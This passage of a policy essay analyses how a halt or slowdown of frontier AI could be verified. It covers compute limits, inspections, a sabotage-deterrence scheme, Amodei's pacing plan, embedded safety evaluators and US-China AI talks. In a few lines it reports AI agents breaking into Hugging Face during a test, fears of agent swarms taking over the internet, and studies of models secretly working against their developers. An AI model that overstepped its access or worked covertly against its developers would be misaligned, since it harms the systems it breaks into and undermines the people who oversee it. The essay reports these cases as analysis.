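Electricity use offers a second check. A site with 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts, and satellites can see the power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs no more power than a large factory, and its owner could disguise it as one. Meter readings also show only that the chips are running, not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

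Inspectors would have to go inside data centers to find out what the chips are being used for. The chips in a conventional training run exchange data constantly, so inspectors could make a large run impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips, while leaving most ordinary use possible. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because much of the work is running a model on tasks, which looks a good deal like ordinary use. Inspectors would also see trade secrets, as Joy worried in 2000.

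Developers could report their own training runs as well. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that they save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could then pick one copy, repeat the next stretch of training, and check whether the result matched the next copy. This would expose a false report about a declared run but not a run on undeclared chips. The rules would also have to count successive runs on the same model as one, or a developer could split a forbidden run into several legal ones.

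None of these methods detects a better algorithm. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after 27 months a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 10²⁵, and inspectors would find no violation of the limit. The parties could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to supervise more and more small clusters.

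Scher and colleagues would instead ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people can work on an idea with a whiteboard. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. The halt itself would make enforcement a little easier, since researchers usually need large experiments to test an idea.

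### Three designs

The draft treaty is the most demanding of three prominent proposals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats of sabotage, and Dario Amodei wants companies to slow down together before governments do.

| | Draft treaty | Threatened sabotage | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the limit | Amount of computing, plus banned research | A rival's judgement that a state is seeking dominance | Whether safeguards are ready, with limits on speed |
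| Who checks | International inspectors | Spies | Evaluators inside each company |
| Response to cheating | Sanctions and, in the last resort, force | Sabotage | Public reports, and later the law |
| When work resumes | When it can proceed without catastrophic risk | No rule | When evaluators confirm the safeguards |

### The draft treaty

Under one proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop dangerous advances but let people keep using existing AI. Members would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, where inspectors could monitor it. A smaller cluster would take at least five years to reach the limit (see the table of hidden chips).

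This design answers Jeans most directly because both leading countries would stop, though each would go without the medicines and other inventions that better AI might have produced. A third country could still try to take advantage, so the coalition would have to keep advanced chips from it. Scher and colleagues would permit members to use force as a last resort. The treaty could therefore lead to an attack, though a country without its own chip factories would find it difficult to advance far enough to provoke one.

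The least satisfactory part of Scher and colleagues' proposal is the rule for restarting. The halt would last until development can proceed without risks such as extinction or misuse, but experts may never agree that it can. A government that expected great benefits would press to end the halt early, and one that was behind its rivals might want it to continue.

They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that new methods could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist.

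### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted to restrain superpowers that do not trust each other enough to sign a treaty. Under what they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this already roughly described the superpowers' position, and recommended making it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities.

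A state restrained by the threat of sabotage does not need to trust its rival. Suppose that one country has stopped and the other is tempted to continue alone for a payoff of 4. Successful sabotage would reduce that payoff to 3, the same as if both had stopped, minus the value *c* of whatever the second country lost. If sabotage works with probability *q*, the second country's expected payoff from continuing is 4 − *q*(1 + *c*), which is less than 3 when *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). To deter it, an attack needs a better than even chance of working if *c* is 1, but only a little over a one in four chance if *c* is 3. The threat of a sufficiently destructive attack can therefore deter a country even if the attack would probably fail.

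The more an attack destroys, the more reason the victim has to retaliate. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, each may doubt that the other would carry out a threat as frightening as bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia. A threat to corrupt some files is believable but not very frightening.

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens a country that attacks, whereas this scheme would have states attack first to stop a rival from acquiring something. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that year that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, while there may be no clear sign that a rival is about to build superintelligence. They also doubted that sabotage would set a project back for long.

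History gives their doubts some support. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer program destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Red lines do not have to be exact for deterrence to work, and a delay may be worth having. Still, a halt that depends on spies judging correctly how close a rival has come could start the war it is meant to prevent. It also gives neither government a reason to believe the other will ever be satisfied.

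### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of AI development for everyone. According to Fortune (2026), these tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one.

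Some of them went further in their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His senior colleague Jakub Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

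On 12 September Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind about the speed of AI development because AI was helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

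Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. This is a better objection to the 2023 letter than Schmidt's, since it would apply even if China had agreed to stop. But it leaves only a short period when models are strong enough to be worth studying but not yet strong enough to do catastrophic harm. If that period lasts only six to twelve months, laws and treaties will probably come too late. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's answer that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei accepts that companies would need help from the government.

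He also wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, so he would keep restricting China's access to chips and protect American models from theft and distillation. How much time this gains depends on the pace of both sides. Suppose American companies halve their speed, gaining a year by taking twenty-four months to do twelve months' work. If they start seven months ahead, they will end up nineteen months' work beyond China's starting point. Chinese companies will still be behind if they work at less than 19/24, or 79 percent, of their former pace. At full pace, they would catch up after fourteen months. Slowing down to gain a year is therefore much less risky for the leader than stopping for a year, but it depends on either export controls or Chinese restraint.

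*America First*, a newsletter essay, goes further and considers whether the United States could slow down alone. It starts from the premise that the United States needs to coordinate with China only if China could otherwise overtake it. On the figures above, China could do so in some cases, but a few months' difference in the American lead changes the result.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. If a verified halt included those states, his only remaining objections would be that AI has great benefits and that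 people can, in his view, build it safely.

Amodei hopes that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz doubts this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and inducing others to do the same, which is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. The underlying disagreement is about how much danger remains when a company does everything well. Slowing down is enough if careful engineering can make that danger very small. Otherwise, a slower race may only postpone the disaster.

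### Whether OpenAI matched Anthropic

Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised on the same day that OpenAI would admit them too. The exchange resembles one of Osgood's small steps because Anthropic announced the measure publicly, invited others to match it, and risked little by going first.

Both companies had trouble carrying out the promise. In October Reuters reported that they had sought considerable control over what the reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They still had no access to customer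 data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI describes the programme as a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo is to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. The table compares Apollo's terms, the most fully documented, with METR's at Anthropic.

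| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves employees in advance and must know before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No veto, and METR may publicly dispute narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information, and Apollo may explain the effect |
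| Use of what employees say | Same rights as for other findings, subject to redaction | OpenAI must confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to other employees.

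Anthropic has therefore largely carried out its commitment, and OpenAI has carried out part of its own. It is less clear that one company's actions caused the other's. In late September both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that also covers independent evaluation. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord without mentioning Altman's promise. OpenAI also had reason to reassure the public after the break-in.

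Admitting evaluators was an easy test of reciprocity because neither company had to slow down. A company that admits evaluators while its rival does not loses some privacy but no time. If full reciprocity proved difficult here, it will be harder to get when each month of compliance sets a company back by a month.

Inspectors verifying an agreement to stop could overlook a violation even with full access if they had to rely on the technology they were inspecting. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

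On 20 October and 5 November, the evaluator METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. It is unclear whether METR's embedded staff wrote them. The second review, which covered AI that speeds up AI research, led to new calls for regulation.

### Executives and the White House

Altman said he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace frontier AI development. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would halt only public use, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

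Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported in September that he cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own Muse models over safety concerns. The example shows that a company can wait when it sees a fault in its own product, but not how to get a company to wait when it sees no fault, or sees one but fears losing to rivals.

President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's essay appeared. But he supported the accord, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The accord's provision for independent evaluation resembles Amodei's first step. A government that wanted the second step would have to let competitors agree on limits or impose the limits itself.

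Chinese reactions to Amodei were no warmer. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and uphold American "monopolistic hegemony". The charge is hostile but not absurd, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its supply of chips, and a mutual halt would keep China in second place for as long as it lasted. Jeans's argument concerns a country that loses its position by stopping, but a country that is behind would lose its chance to catch up, and even thorough verification would not remove that objection. A deal would probably have to offer China something else, such as access to AI services or easier trade.

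### The dialogue between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The two governments described the agreement differently. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, says that the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" and that the next exchange would take place by November. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would disclose.

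China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and the channel. Its only comment on the name was that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that a ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance of AI and said the United Nations should have a central role.

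A channel for reporting incidents could help even if neither country slows down. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick message might keep China from treating it as an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. These reports could later become part of a verification system. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

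Events in the following months partly supported him. In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese firms rent abroad.

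Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said more generally that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) repeats Xinhua's account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety but gives no details, so Bessent's narrower description is safer to rely on. It is not clear whether the formal exchange due by November took place as a separate meeting.

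The military agreement limits one use of AI but not its development. It would also be very hard to verify, since an outsider cannot see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice. Both governments can accept it easily because neither has much to gain from letting a machine start a war.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that AI needed careful handling but that the United States would not allow any global regulation to control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Bessent said the next day that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If this is the government's settled view, better inspections will not persuade it to accept a conditional halt, because it would rather continue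 even if China stopped. Governments do change their minds, as Eisenhower and Reagan did about nuclear weapons. The next opportunity is in December, when Trump and Xi are expected to meet again, in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
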